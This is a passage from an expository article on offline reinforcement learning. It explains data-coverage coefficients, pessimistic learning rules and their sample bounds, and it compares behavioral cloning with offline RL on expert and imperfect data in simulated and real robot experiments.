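In the average drivers' log from the opening example, the right action in mid-lane makes up 92.15% of the frames, and steering back from the kerb makes up 2%. Suppose gusts of wind push even the best driver towards the kerb 1% of the time. The ratio of the best policy's frequency to the log's is then 0.99/0.9215 = 1.07 in mid-lane and 0.01/0.02 = 0.5 near the kerb, so $C^*$, the larger of the two, is 1.07. For an expert's log recorded on a calm day, with no frames near the kerb, $C^*$ is infinite.

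A policy that creeps along the kerb and never steers back spends all its time on a pair that makes up 1% of the average drivers' log. Its coefficient is therefore 100, so $C_{\text{all}}$ is at least 100. The dataset is poor as measured by $C_{\text{all}}$ but excellent as measured by $C^*$. If the learner can cope with the gaps, $C^*$ is the relevant measure, because nobody wants the car to creep along the kerb.

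In some environments, no dataset can achieve good global coverage. Jiang and Xie give the example of a tree in which every sequence of choices leads somewhere different. With two choices at each of 20 junctions, there are about a million routes, and however a developer divides the data among them, at least one route gets no more than a millionth. So $C_{\text{all}}$ is at least a million, while $C^*$ is only 10 if a tenth of the records follow the best route. In other environments, a small number $d$ of hidden factors governs how states follow one another, and a well-chosen dataset can keep $C_{\text{all}}$ below $d$ times the number of actions.

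The coefficient compares state-action pairs rather than whole episodes, which makes the case for imperfect demonstrators much stronger. No demonstrator has to perform the whole task well, as long as someone performs each part well. Suppose people choose at random between two actions for 20 steps, always in the same state. A particular sequence of 20 choices occurs about once in a million episodes, yet each action makes up half the data, so the coefficient of any fixed policy is at most 2.

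This advantage depends on states recurring. Jiang and Xie point out that when the state is the full history of an episode, the coefficient becomes a ratio over whole histories, and the rare-sequence problem returns. A language model's state at the token level is such a history, so the model can benefit from other people's partial successes only if it generalises from one text to similar ones.

### One state and ten thousand records

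The simplest case, called a multi-armed bandit, has one state, and the learner must pick the best of several actions, each with a noisy reward between 0 and 1. The optimal policy always takes the best action, so $C^*$ is one divided by that action's share of the data. Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues proved in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (2021) that a cautious learner's expected shortfall is at most about $\sqrt{C^*/N}$, where $N$ is the number of records.

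Suppose three actions are worth 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 on average, and there are 10,000 records. The last column leaves out constants and logarithms, so its numbers can be compared with one another but aren't predictions.

| Demonstrator | Best action's share of the data | $C^*$ | $\sqrt{C^*/N}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always takes the 0.6 action | 0 | infinite | no guarantee |
| Takes the best action one time in 100 | 1% | 100 | 0.1 |
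| Divides the records equally among all three | a third | 3 | 0.017 |
| Always takes the best action | 100% | 1 | 0.01 |

The demonstrator who always takes the 0.6 action and the one who divides the records equally among the actions both earn 0.6 on average, so they are equally far from optimal. But a learner can find the 0.9 action in the varied records, while the narrow records contain only the 0.6 action. Even the demonstrator in the second row may be more useful than the narrow one. If the other 99% of that demonstrator's choices were the worst action, the average reward would be only 0.306, but the log would still have 100 records of the best action to learn from.

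The optimal demonstrator still does best, so the table does not support preferring varied data to flawless data. $C^*$ can equal 1 only if the data match the optimal policy exactly, so the coefficient measures optimality and coverage together. It does not measure how bad the other records are. If a third of the data show the best action, the bound is the same whether the remaining two thirds are nearly as good or very bad.

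Premise (2), that imperfect demonstrators record the needed states and good actions in them, therefore amounts to $C^*$ being reasonably small. The bound depends on the ratio of $C^*$ to $N$, so if $C^*$ is ten times larger, a learner needs ten times as much data to get the same bound. If the best action appears in 1% of the records, a learner needs a million records to get the bound that 10,000 flawless ones would give.

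### Why the best-looking action is a bad choice

A learner that picks the action with the highest average reward in its records can choose badly when an action has few records. Suppose a common action always gives a reward of 0.8, and a rare one gives 1 with probability 0.4 and 0 otherwise. The log has 9,999 records of the common action and one of the rare action. With probability 0.4, that one record has a reward of 1, and the learner picks the rare action, whose expected reward is only 0.4. The average loss is 0.16, and it would be the same with a million records if only one of them were of the rare action.

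Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that this can happen with any number of records. For each number, there is a problem with two actions in which picking the best-looking one loses a constant amount on average. The driver who cut across a verge illustrated this danger, which is behind premise (4). Broad data make it worse in one respect, because each extra action with only a few records is another that might look good by luck.

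The remedy is a form of pessimism called the lower-confidence-bound rule. It works as follows:

1. Take the dataset and an acceptable failure probability $\delta$.
2. For each state $s$ and action $a$, count the records, $N(s,a)$.
3. If there are none, set the estimated reward $\hat r(s,a)$ to zero.
4. Otherwise, set $\hat r(s,a)$ to the average reward in those records.
5. Compute a penalty that shrinks as the count grows,

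$$b(s,a) = \sqrt{\frac{2000\,\log(2S|A|/\delta)}{\max(N(s,a),\,1)}}$$

where $S$ is the number of states and $|A|$ the number of actions.

6. In each state, choose the action with the largest $\hat r(s,a) - b(s,a)$.

A simpler penalty, $1/\sqrt{N(s,a)}$, shows the effect. The common action scores 0.8 − 0.01 = 0.79, while the rare action scores at most 1 − 1 = 0, so one lucky record no longer ranks it first. The published constant of 2,000 is convenient for the proof but far too large for ordinary use. With one state, two actions, and $\delta$ at one in 10,000, even an action with 10,000 records gets a penalty of about 1.46, which exceeds the whole range of possible rewards.

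Jiang and Xie give a short proof that the rule works. Let $R(a)$ be the true average reward of an action and $R^-(a)$ its penalised estimate, and suppose that every penalised estimate is below the truth, as it is with high probability. If $a^*$ is the best action and $\hat a$ the chosen one, then

$$R(a^*) - R(\hat a) \;\le\; R(a^*) - R^-(\hat a) \;\le\; R(a^*) - R^-(a^*)$$

because $R^-(\hat a)$ is no higher than $R(\hat a)$, and $\hat a$ has the highest penalised estimate of all. The loss is therefore at most the amount by which the learner underestimates the best action. Errors about every other action drop out, and with them the need for global coverage. Since the best action has about $N/C^*$ records, and the error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of records, the loss is around $\sqrt{C^*/N}$. When $C^*$ is at least 2, no method can improve on that rate by more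 than a logarithmic factor.

### When copying works better

If the best action fills more than half of the records, the learner doesn't need rewards at all. It can copy the most frequent action, and its expected loss is at most

$$\left(\frac{2\sqrt{C^*-1}}{C^*}\right)^{N}$$

This rearranges the bound that Rashidinejad and colleagues prove. With 100 records, two thirds of which show the best action, $C^*$ is 1.5 and the loss is at most 0.003, whereas $\sqrt{C^*/N}$ is 0.12. People are easy to learn from when they face the same decision every time and err less than half the time, and copying them is then better than weighing noisy rewards.

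At $C^* = 2$ the expression in brackets equals 1 and the guarantee disappears. Above 2, a worse action may be the most frequent one. If people take the best action a third of the time and a mediocre one the other two thirds, more data make the copier more likely to choose the mediocre one. The lower-confidence-bound rule still finds the best action because it uses the rewards.

Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that no single penalty setting is best on both sides of the threshold. With no penalty, the rule picks the best-looking action, and with an enormous one it picks the most frequent. For the rule to match the copier's very fast rate at $C^* = 1.5$, the penalty must grow as a power of $N$, but a penalty that large makes the rule learn more slowly than necessary at $C^* = 6$. To choose the penalty, a developer would need to know in advance whether most of the recorded actions are right,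 which is often unknown with human data.

This changes once there are two or more states. In a *contextual bandit*, the learner sees a state, picks an action and gets a reward, but the action doesn't affect which state comes next. A language model fits this description when each whole response is treated as one action. Copying the recorded actions can fail even when nearly all of them are right, because the mistakes may be concentrated in one state.

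Suppose a log has 1,100 frames, each treated as a separate decision. In 900 the car is in mid-lane and the driver acts correctly. In the other 200 the car is near the kerb, and the driver steers back in 99 and fails to in 101. The finished car will spend 10% of its time near the kerb. The largest ratio, for steering back near the kerb, is 0.1/0.09, so $C^*$ is only 1.11, and 91% of the recorded actions are right. But the copier takes the wrong action every time it nears the kerb, and ten times as much data in the same proportions wouldn't change that. A learner with rewards can compare the outcomes of the 99 corrections and the 101 failures, and has enough of both to tell which action is better.

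For contextual bandits the rule's expected loss is at most about

$$\sqrt{\frac{S(C^*-1)}{N}} + \frac{S}{N}$$

and here it is within logarithmic factors of the best possible for every value of $C^*$. With 100 states and 10,000 records, the formula gives 0.01 for flawless data, 0.042 at $C^* = 1.1$ and 0.15 at $C^* = 3$. So departures from optimal behaviour cost the most at the start: the first 10% of excess in the coefficient quadruples the bound. The $S/N$ term remains even for a perfect demonstrator, because some states will by chance have no record of the best action.

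Driving is harder because each action affects the next state. For such problems, the rule adds the estimated value of the next state to each penalised reward and repeats the calculation until it covers enough future steps. The loss still falls as $\sqrt{C^*/N}$, but it now grows with the number of states and with the effective horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is the discount on later rewards. Rashidinejad and colleagues left a gap between their upper and lower bounds, which later work largely closed. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) reports that theorists settled the basic limits for finite problems only very recently, and not yet for every standard version.

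### A less demanding coefficient

The sharper results use a *clipped* coefficient, which Bahrami, Mortensen and Talebi (2026), in *Provably Efficient Offline Discounted Reinforcement Learning under Recursive Entropic Risk*, set beside the original:

$$C^*_{\text{clipped}} = \max_{s,a} \frac{\min\{d^*(s,a),\, 1/S\}}{\mu(s,a)}$$

Here $d^*$ is the optimal policy's occupancy. Because of the $1/S$ cap, the data don't have to include a state in proportion to how often that policy visits it.

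Imagine 1,000 states, with the best policy spending half its time in one of them (cruising on a motorway, say) and the rest evenly among the others. The data give each state the same number of records, half of them showing the best action. Then $\mu$ is 0.0005 for every pair that matters. The ordinary coefficient is 0.5/0.0005 = 1,000, because the motorway looks badly neglected. The clipped coefficient is 0.001/0.0005 = 2. Using the clipped version, the number of samples needed for a shortfall of $\varepsilon$ is roughly

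$$\frac{S\,C^*_{\text{clipped}}}{(1-\gamma)^3\,\varepsilon^2}$$

which matches the lower bound up to logarithms. By this measure, thousands of extra hours of motorway driving add little once the learner knows what to do there, and a developer can afford to record rare states more often than they will occur in use.

Bahrami and colleagues also show that much more data is required if the goal is to avoid bad outcomes and not just to do well on average. They score policies with an entropic risk measure, applied at every step, in which a parameter $\beta$ sets how heavily poor outcomes count. Their lower bound on the number of samples grows exponentially with $\beta/(1-\gamma)$. At an effective horizon of 100 steps, and ignoring constants, moving from no risk aversion to $\beta = 0.1$ multiplies the data requirement by about 220. At $\beta = 0.2$ the factor is over a million. A dataset that is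 ample for good average performance may therefore be inadequate for a developer who needs to avoid bad outcomes reliably.

### Caution when there are too many states to count

A car's camera will never record the same image twice, so counting records per state is useless. The learner has to generalise, usually by learning a *value function*, which estimates the total future reward from taking an action in a state. Jiang and Xie describe a version of pessimism for this setting:

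1. For each candidate policy, keep every value function that fits the data about as well as chance errors would allow.
2. Score the policy by the lowest value that any of these functions gives it.
3. Choose the policy with the highest score.

A policy that stays close to the data has a narrow range of possible values, so its score is close to the truth. A policy that departs from the data could be wonderful or terrible, and gets the score of the terrible case. With $n$ records, a set $\mathcal F$ of candidate value functions and a set $\Pi$ of candidate policies, the shortfall is at most about

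$$\frac{V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal F||\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}$$

where $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible total reward. The number of states no longer appears. Without pessimism, $C$ is the maximum over all candidate policies. With pessimism, it is the coefficient of the single policy the learner is trying to match. In the tree of routes, that is the difference between a million and 10.

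The policy to match can be suboptimal. If nobody recorded the best route but several people recorded a decent one, the guarantee applies to the decent route. A variant scores each policy by how much it improves on a reference policy, such as the demonstrators' own. The resulting policy is never worse than the reference, as long as the true environment is among those the learner hasn't ruled out.

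Generalisation can also make the coefficient overstate the coverage problem. When computed state by state, the coefficient is infinite if the target policy reaches even one state missing from the data. But when a state's value depends linearly on known features, the data only need to include the combinations of features that the target policy encounters, or for some purposes just the average combination. If the features represent the left and right kerbs as mirror images, a log of drifts to the left can cover drifts to the right.

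Theorists have found a similar relaxation for learners with a KL penalty. According to *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (2026), researchers first reached the optimal rate of $1/n$ for the penalised objective by assuming uniform coverage of all policies. Later work used pessimism to replace that assumption with single-policy coverage.

### Good coverage is not always enough

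Besides coverage, the guarantee for large state spaces assumes that the set of candidate value functions includes the right ones and is *Bellman complete* for the policy the learner wants to match. This means that updating any function in the set by looking one step ahead produces a function that is also in the set. Adding more functions doesn't necessarily help, because the update of each new function may fall outside the set.

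Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021) prove in *Offline Reinforcement Learning* that some extra assumption of this kind is necessary. They construct problems with two actions and only two candidate value functions, and for every policy one of the two is correct. The coefficient is at most 16 for all policies, so the data have excellent global coverage. Ordinary supervised learning would need few examples to choose between two candidates, but here every method needs a number of samples at least proportional to $S^{1/3}$ to avoid a large loss, where $S$ is the number of states and can be arbitrarily large. With $10^{30}$ states, that is on the order of ten billion samples.

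The cause is what Foster and colleagues call *over-coverage*. The data include states that no policy can reach, and these create false correlations that hide how the reachable states behave. An online learner would never encounter those states, so they wouldn't affect it. Real demonstrators can't record unreachable states either, but a second theorem covers data from actual policies. There, the misleading records come from states that are merely rare, and the number of samples must be either polynomial in the number of states or exponential in the coefficient or the horizon.

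These worst-case constructions are evidence that extra breadth can be harmful, though they don't show that it is harmful in ordinary tasks. If a developer adds records from situations the finished policy will rarely encounter, the learner has to fit those records too, and its assumptions have to hold in those situations.

A newer result concerns single-policy coverage. Liu, Snyder and Wei (2026), in *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q∗-Approximation and Partial Coverage*, ask whether Bellman completeness makes up for the missing global coverage when the learner models only the optimal value function. It doesn't. Their counterexample resembles a choice between two roads:

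- One road pays 0.5 on average at the start and the other pays slightly more, 0.5 + $\Delta$. The better road leads to region B and the other to region A.
- At the end of region B, the action that the demonstrators always took pays 1.
- At the end of region A, the same action pays nothing. Of two actions that nobody recorded there, one pays 1 and the other −2.

Under perfect play both regions are worth 1, so the optimal value function doesn't distinguish them. But a cautious learner has to take the recorded action at the end, which makes region B worth 1 and region A worth 0, so it needs to know which path leads to B. It can look for the small difference in reward, which takes around $1/\Delta^2$ records, or 10,000 when $\Delta$ is 0.01. Or it can match intermediate states across separate records, which takes around $\sqrt{S}$ records. Until then it has to guess, which loses about 0.5 on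 average, even though $C^*$ is at most 2. In simpler problems, confusing two actions that differ in value by 0.01 loses only 0.01.

Jiang and Xie's guarantee avoids this problem by requiring the candidate set to include the value function of every policy, including those that take only recorded actions. Liu and colleagues show that learning also becomes feasible again if the best action is clearly better than the runner-up in every state, or if the objective includes a suitable penalty for leaving a reference policy. With such a penalty, the shortfall relative to the penalised objective again shrinks as $\sqrt{C^*/n}$.

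They also show that "pessimism" can refer to two rules with very different results. Suppose the data leave two possibilities. Either action $x$ has reward 1 and $y$ has reward 0, or $x$ has reward 0.49 and $y$ has reward 0.51. The first rule scores each action by its worst case, which is 0.49 for $x$ and 0 for $y$, and chooses $x$. The second rule assumes the possibility where the best available reward is lower, at 0.51, and chooses the best action there, which is $y$. If the other possibility is true, choosing $y$ loses 1 relative to the best action, whereas choosing $x$ never loses more than 0.02. Theoretical work on optimal value functions has often used the second rule.

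### What caution cannot supply

Nobody can normally compute $C^*$ for a real dataset. It depends on the optimal policy, which the learner is still trying to find, and on the states that policy would reach, which depend on the environment. Jiang and Xie note that the coefficient is generally unavailable even for a known policy. Their method doesn't need it as an input, but developers still have no direct way to tell whether their data are good enough. Steier recommends estimating proxies for coverage, such as density ratios, before changing a policy, and holding off deployment if they suggest coverage is poor.

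Pessimism also can't find a good action that nobody recorded. If every driver in a log takes bends too fast, a cautious learner will give the slow approach a low score because it is unfamiliar. The learner also underrates good actions that are rare, though less severely. With the simplified penalty of $1/\sqrt{N(s,a)}$, an action worth 0.9 with four records scores about 0.4, so it ranks below an action worth 0.6 with 400 records, which scores 0.55. An offline learner can't try the rarer action, so someone has to record it more often.

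The penalties are also hard to get right outside simple models. Jiang and Xie explain that the lowest-value scoring requires a difficult two-sided optimisation when the value functions are neural networks, and that networks don't provide reliable error bars for single predictions. Practical systems use approximations that break the guarantees. A common one penalises the learner for departing from the demonstrators' action probabilities. This limits the logarithm of the ratio between the two policies, so the ratio itself can still become exponentially large. The penalty also restricts the choice of action one state at a time, whereas the coefficient depends on where a whole sequence of actions leads.

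## Expert data compared with imperfect data in simulated control and robotics

Even without knowing $C^*$, researchers can compare a learner trained on expert data with one trained on the same amount of imperfect data. *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?* (2022) reports that, on three robot tasks, offline reinforcement learning from noisy data succeeded roughly three to six times as often as cloning from the same amount of expert data. But only the offline learner saw rewards, so the result doesn't directly show how much the extra coverage helped.

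### What each method can guarantee

The theorems behind the comparison assume that the rewards in any episode add up to at most 1, as they do when a robot simply succeeds or fails. The clone copies the demonstrators' action frequencies in states it has seen and acts at random in all others. The offline learner uses pessimism, with a tighter penalty than the lower-confidence-bound rule. Let $S$ be the number of states, $N$ the number of records and $H$ the effective horizon. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the clone loses at most

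$$\frac{(C^*-1)H}{2} + \frac{SH}{N}$$

and the offline learner loses at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{C^*SH}{N}} + \frac{C^*SH}{N}$$

The clone's first term comes from the demonstrators' own mistakes, so more records don't reduce it. They do reduce both of the offline learner's terms.

Suppose there are 1,000 states, an effective horizon of 100 steps and ten million records. With flawless data ($C^* = 1$), the clone loses at most 0.01 and the offline learner at most 0.11, so cloning has the better guarantee. At $C^* = 1.02$, the clone's bound exceeds 1, the maximum value of an episode, while the offline learner's bound has barely changed. Even at $C^* = 4$, the offline learner loses at most 0.24. In this example, cloning has the better guarantee only while $C^*$ is below about 1.002, which would be hard for human demonstrators to achieve.

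No method can do much better than cloning when the data are flawless. For any learner, there is provably a problem on which it loses at least a constant times $SH/N$, even when a perfect expert produced all the data. The loss again comes from states missing from the data, where an offline learner must guess, as the clone does.

In practice, $C^*$ is rarely exactly 1, even with a flawless expert. If the car starts its trips from a different street than the expert did, the best policy visits states in different proportions from those in the log, so $C^*$ rises even though every recorded action was right.

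### Critical states

Offline learning can also match or beat cloning on nearly perfect data if most decisions leave room for error. A robot arm reaching for a cup can approach it along many paths, but it has to close its fingers in the right place, so the moment of grasping is a *critical state*. Similarly, a robot crossing a wide hall can take almost any path until it reaches the narrow doorway at the end, where it needs to take a particular action.

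Formally, a state is non-critical if it has a large set of actions whose value is within $\varepsilon/H$ of the best, where $\varepsilon$ is small, and every action outside the set is worse by a clear margin. An offline learner can use rewards to find this set quickly and can then choose any action in it. Behavioral cloning doesn't use rewards, so it can't distinguish the demonstrator's harmless variations from harmful ones.

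The researchers show that a suitable offline learner does at least as well as cloning, up to constant factors, if critical states take up no more than $1/H$ of any policy's time, or about one step per episode. The proof assumes that each state appears in the data exactly as often as the best policy would visit it, and that the data include every action in every state at least some minimum number of times. Few expert logs meet the second condition, because experts don't try every action. A good driver, for example, doesn't try every steering angle.

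Experiments tested the idea in small grid worlds, where the agent had to reach a goal without stepping into lava and had a 10% chance of moving in the wrong direction. The grids had one critical state per route, three per route, or only critical states. Cloning did best when the expert's data matched the test conditions. When the expert had started from different places, offline learning did much better, although the expert behaved the same way in each state. Mixing in more data from a random policy also widened offline learning's lead.

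### When noise improves the guarantee

A separate theorem for data from a noisy expert requires the data to over-represent states that the best policy visits only occasionally. For some threshold $b$, every state-action pair that takes up at least $b/H$ of the best policy's time must make up at least $b$ of the data. With $H = 100$ and $b = 0.01$, a steering correction that the best driver makes once in 10,000 steps must account for at least one record in 100. A perfect driver wouldn't provide that many corrections, but a noisy driver who keeps drifting towards the kerb might.

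Under this condition the offline learner's loss is at most about

$$\sqrt{\frac{H}{bN}} + \frac{H}{bN} + \sqrt{b} + \frac{C^*S}{N}$$

The researchers set $b$ to about $\sqrt H/N$ and conclude that the loss grows with the square root of the horizon, whereas the clone's loss on expert data grows in proportion to the horizon. This is the theoretical basis for preferring noisy data in long tasks. But at that value of $b$, the bound's second term alone equals $\sqrt H$. An episode can't be worth more than 1, so the bound is consistent with the policy failing completely.

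Larger values of $b$ give a usable bound. With $b = 0.01$ and the same 1,000 states and ten million records, the offline learner loses at most about 0.13 at a horizon of 100. Cloning flawless data still has the better guarantee there, with a bound of 0.01. At a horizon of 10,000, the clone's bound reaches 1 and guarantees nothing, while the offline learner's is about 0.52. But the larger $b$ makes the condition on the data much harder to meet. At most 100 pairs can each have a 1% share of the data, so the best policy must spend nearly all its time on 100 pairs or fewer. The theorem therefore gives more support for using noisy data in long tasks that keep returning to the same few situations, such as walking, than in long tasks in general.

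### The drawer experiments

In the robot tasks, a simulated arm had to open a drawer and grasp the object inside. In the easiest version, nothing blocked the drawer. In the others, an open upper drawer or a loose object blocked it, and the robot had to clear the obstruction first. The only reward was 1 for a successful grasp.

For each task, the researchers collected expert data by recording 5,000 runs of a nearly perfect scripted controller and discarding the failures. They also recorded 5,000 runs of a noisy version of the script, which succeeded on the drawer tasks only 40% to 50% of the time. The offline learner was conservative Q-learning (CQL), which is designed to keep its value estimates low. The table gives each trained policy's success rate as a percentage.

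| Task | Cloning, expert data | CQL, expert data | CQL, noisy data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loose object in the way | 14.5 | 23.5 | 85.7 |
| Upper drawer in the way | 17.4 | 49.7 | 90.3 |
| Nothing in the way | 33.2 | 51.9 | 92.4 |

The noisy script failed about half the time on the drawer tasks, yet a policy trained on its runs succeeded about 90% of the time. The gap between the first and last columns is wider for the 80-step task with the loose object than for the 40-step task with nothing in the way. The researchers take this as support for their claim about long horizons, though the 80-step task is also more complicated.

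CQL needed careful tuning to reach the scores in the middle column. With its ordinary settings, it scored 12.3%, 20.0% and 22.8% on the expert data, no real improvement over cloning. The tuning used only the recorded data, whereas the researchers gave cloning the benefit of its best result at any point in training.

Cloning fared better on human demonstrations with a simulated robotic hand. It succeeded 86.3% of the time at opening a door, compared with 79.1% for tuned CQL. CQL led on hammering a nail, by 78.1% to 71.0%, and the methods were about level on twirling a pen. Both failed completely at picking up and moving a ball. Each method had only three training runs, and the uncertainties are around 5 to 9 points, so none of these differences is conclusive.

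### Coverage or rewards?

The first and last columns of the drawer table differ in both data and method, and the middle column partly separates the two effects. With nothing in the way, success rises by 59 points, of which 19 come from switching to CQL on the same expert data and 40 from then switching to noisy data. With the loose object, the corresponding gains are 9 and 62 points.

The second step should not be credited entirely to coverage. The noisy runs visited more states, but their rewards also let CQL distinguish failed attempts from successful ones. The expert runs all succeeded, so their rewards offered no such comparison. Separating these effects would require one clone trained on all the noisy runs and another trained only on the noisy runs that succeeded, and the drawer experiments include neither.

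Experiments on seven Atari games come closer. The expert data were a million steps from the end of a game-playing agent's training. For the noisy data, the researchers replaced half of these with steps from the beginning of training, when the agent played almost at random. They also tested a "one-step" method that falls between cloning and full offline learning. It estimates how good each action is if the demonstrator acts as usual afterward, then copies the demonstrator with more weight on the better actions.

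| Game | Cloning, expert data | CQL, expert data | One-step method, noisy data | CQL, noisy data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 110 | 106 | 100 | 94 |
| Breakout | 76 | 95 | 26 | 87 |
| Asterix | 41 | 80 | 30 | 158 |
| Space Invaders | 41 | 54 | 31 | 64 |
| Q*bert | 121 | 99 | 106 | 89 |
| Enduro | 79 | 127 | 69 | 149 |
| Seaquest | 63 | 85 | 23 | 125 |

The one-step method was trained on the broader data with rewards, yet it scored below a plain clone of the expert in all seven games. Besides rewards and coverage, the learner needed to *stitch*, which means joining good stretches from different runs into a route that no single run had followed from start to finish. CQL does this by repeatedly passing value estimates back from later states to earlier ones.

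CQL scored higher with noisy data than with expert data in four games and lower in three. It is trained with rewards in both cases, so this comparison is a fairer test of the data than the drawer experiments, and the results are much less one-sided. Many of the scores are uncertain by 10 points or more.

Another experiment widened coverage without using worse demonstrators. A scripted expert steered a four-legged robot through a medium-sized maze, starting either always from the same place or from many places, and each dataset had 500,000 recorded steps. The varied starts raised CQL's success rate from 55.9% to 67.0%, but the clone's only from 53.2% to 55.2%. The robot always began in the same place at test time, so CQL was apparently using what it had learned from other routes.

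### Where trained policies go wrong

Two years later, *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?* examined where offline policies make their mistakes. The researchers trained policies on fixed data for six simulated tasks, including mazes, a kitchen and a robotic hand, then continued training them with live practice. During this practice, they compared each policy's actions with those of a near-optimal expert in states from the training data, held-out states from the same dataset, and states the policy itself reached.

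In many of the tasks, the extra practice improved performance and reduced the error in the states that the policy reached, while the error in the dataset's states stayed flat. The error in the policy's own states was the best predictor of performance. The researchers infer that current methods already learn about as much as they can within the data, and that policies fail mainly because they meet unfamiliar states. The first conclusion is weaker than the second, because an error can stay flat without being small. The measure also penalizes a policy for passing an obstacle on the left when the expert passes on the right, even if both routes are equally good.

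They then tested coverage against optimality by recording an expert with different amounts of random noise added to its actions. DART and similar methods train the learner on the expert's corrections, but here the noisy actions stay in the data, and the learner has to work out from rewards which ones to avoid. In a large maze and a pen-twirling task, each with eight training runs per setting, performance generally improved as the noise widened the range of states, even though the demonstrations got worse. The advice to put coverage first rests on these results, which come from two simulated tasks where the noisy data stayed fairly close to an expert's route.

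How much a learner gained from broad data depended on how it turned value estimates into actions. A common method, weighted cloning, copies all the recorded actions but gives the better ones more weight. If one record has a weight of $e^{10}$ and another $e^2$, the first counts about 3,000 times as much, so a few records can dominate the training. The alternative adjusts the policy directly towards actions with higher estimated value, with a penalty for straying from the data.

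The difference was largest on datasets from ExORL, a benchmark of data that agents recorded while exploring without a task. On its walking task, the weighted clone scored 99 and the direct method 191. On data from a partly trained hopping robot, the weighted clone scored 53 and the direct method 52. A team that gathers broad data and trains on it with weighted cloning may see little benefit and wrongly blame the data.

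Policies can also improve in unfamiliar states without better coverage. In the large maze, cloning worked much better after the researchers expressed the robot's position in a different coordinate system that contained the same information, although its errors on training and held-out states hardly changed. The new coordinates made unfamiliar places look more like familiar ones. The researchers also improved many policies during use by nudging each action in the direction that raised its estimated value.

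### When broad data fall short

More recent work is less favourable to imperfect data. *Cross-Embodiment Offline Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Robot Datasets* (Abe, Osa and colleagues, 2026) trained a single policy to control 16 simulated walking robots. Each robot contributed a million steps to each dataset. One dataset came from fully trained controllers, and another was sampled evenly from their whole training history. In a third, 70% of the steps came from the early, clumsy part of training. The scores below are average rewards.

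| Data | Cloning | Offline learning |
|---|---|---|
| Expert, forwards | 63.3 | 63.4 |
| Expert, backwards | 67.2 | 67.1 |
| Whole training history, forwards | 49.7 | 54.6 |
| Whole training history, backwards | 42.9 | 51.9 |
| 70% early training, forwards | 30.5 | 36.6 |
| 70% early training, backwards | 41.4 | 38.7 |

Each row compares the methods on identical data. Using rewards made no difference with expert data and helped on three of the four mixed datasets. But cloning the expert data beat offline learning on every mixture by at least 8 points with the same number of steps, the opposite of the drawer result.

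Results for individual robots varied widely around the average. Abe and colleagues also trained a separate offline policy for each robot. When they replaced the expert data for forward walking with the mixture dominated by data from early training, five robots scored higher than before, including a small humanoid that rose from 89 to 103. Four hardly changed. Scores fell sharply for the other seven, including a two-legged robot that dropped from 79 to 1.

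The results don't explain why these groups differ, but the makeup of the data suggests one reason. The noisy drawer script still produced recognisable attempts to open the drawer, so its mistakes fell near a successful run. Data from a robot that has just begun learning to walk mostly show it falling over. Such data add states, but many are ones a competent walker won't reach, and each added record takes the place of an expert one.

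### Adding cheap data without task rewards

Rewards are a demanding requirement for physical robots, because somebody has to define success and detect it. Huang, Scalise and colleagues (2025), in *Using Non-Expert Data to Robustify Imitation Learning via Offline Reinforcement Learning*, did without them. Their method, RISE, needs to know only which records came from an expert. It works like this:

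1. Give every expert step a reward of 1 and every other step a reward of 0.
2. Learn values from all the data together. A non-expert step that leads back towards expert territory gets a high value, although its own reward is 0.
3. Train a model to propose actions like those in the data, and deliberately blur it, so that it also proposes actions recorded in similar states.
4. When the robot acts, choose the proposed action with the highest value.

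Without the blurring, the model proposes only the actions recorded very close by, and the robot can't move from one run to another.

The experts demonstrated each task from a narrow range of starting positions. People then added a larger set of easily collected data. For some tasks this was aimless play, such as pushing the object around, and for others it was poor or failed attempts. The table shows success rates in percent for selected tasks.

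| Task and added data | Cloning, expert data only | Cloning, all data | Offline learning without blurring | RISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square peg, play | 18.7 | 0.0 | 19.6 | 50.7 |
| Assembling pieces, play | 14.7 | 2.0 | 16.3 | 70.7 |
| Threading, play | 17.3 | 0.0 | 9.8 | 22.7 |
| Square peg, poor attempts | 8.0 | 34.0 | 41.3 | 56.0 |
| Tidying a mug, poor attempts | 31.3 | 32.7 | 36.7 | 40.7 |
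| Lampshade on a real robot, play | 17.5 | 45.0 | 10.0 | 82.5 |
| Furniture leg on a real robot, poor attempts | 25.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 50.0 |

The second column gives the comparison that the drawer experiments lacked. In simulation, cloning the play data along with the expert data performed very badly. The play data contained the states the robot needed and useful movements within them, but the clone could not tell which movements served the task. Premise (3), that the learner must be able to tell good recorded actions from bad, was therefore not met, and the wider coverage did harm. Poor attempts are at least attempts at the right task, and cloning them raised success with the square peg from 8% to 34%.

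RISE did best in every row with no information about success beyond the expert label, so broad data can be useful without task rewards. The gain was small in threading, which requires precision. Huang and colleagues warn that the user has to know where a task can tolerate blurred actions, and that expert and non-expert data sometimes don't overlap even after blurring.

The researchers added the non-expert data to the expert data rather than replacing it, and they tested the robots from a wider range of starting positions than the experts had shown, where extra coverage should help most. The experiment therefore didn't directly compare experts with novices. Its results make a good case for keeping the failed attempts that robotics teams usually throw away, but they don't show that a team should hire fewer experts.

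Robots can also produce such data themselves. Huang and colleagues ran a weak policy, added its successes to the expert data and its failures to the non-expert data, and retrained. After two rounds, the success rate had risen from 26% to 49% for assembling pieces and from 20% to 60% for the lampshade task. Someone still has to judge whether each run succeeded, but that is easier than demonstrating the task again.

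### Removing the worst demonstrations

The best evidence for putting quality first comes from behavior cloning on demonstrations by people of mixed ability. Robomimic, a benchmark that Mandlekar and colleagues released in 2021, includes demonstrations by six people of differing skill controlling a simulated arm. Sojib, Arthanat and Begum (2026) recount in *An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning* that the Robomimic researchers found removing the worst demonstrations could significantly improve the trained policies.

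Sojib and colleagues rank demonstrations by how smoothly the robot's hand moves. They break the hand's path into slow and fast oscillations and add up their strengths. Novices tend to jerk, overshoot and correct themselves, which raises the total. The ranking takes about ten seconds per task and doesn't measure whether the demonstrator completed the task.

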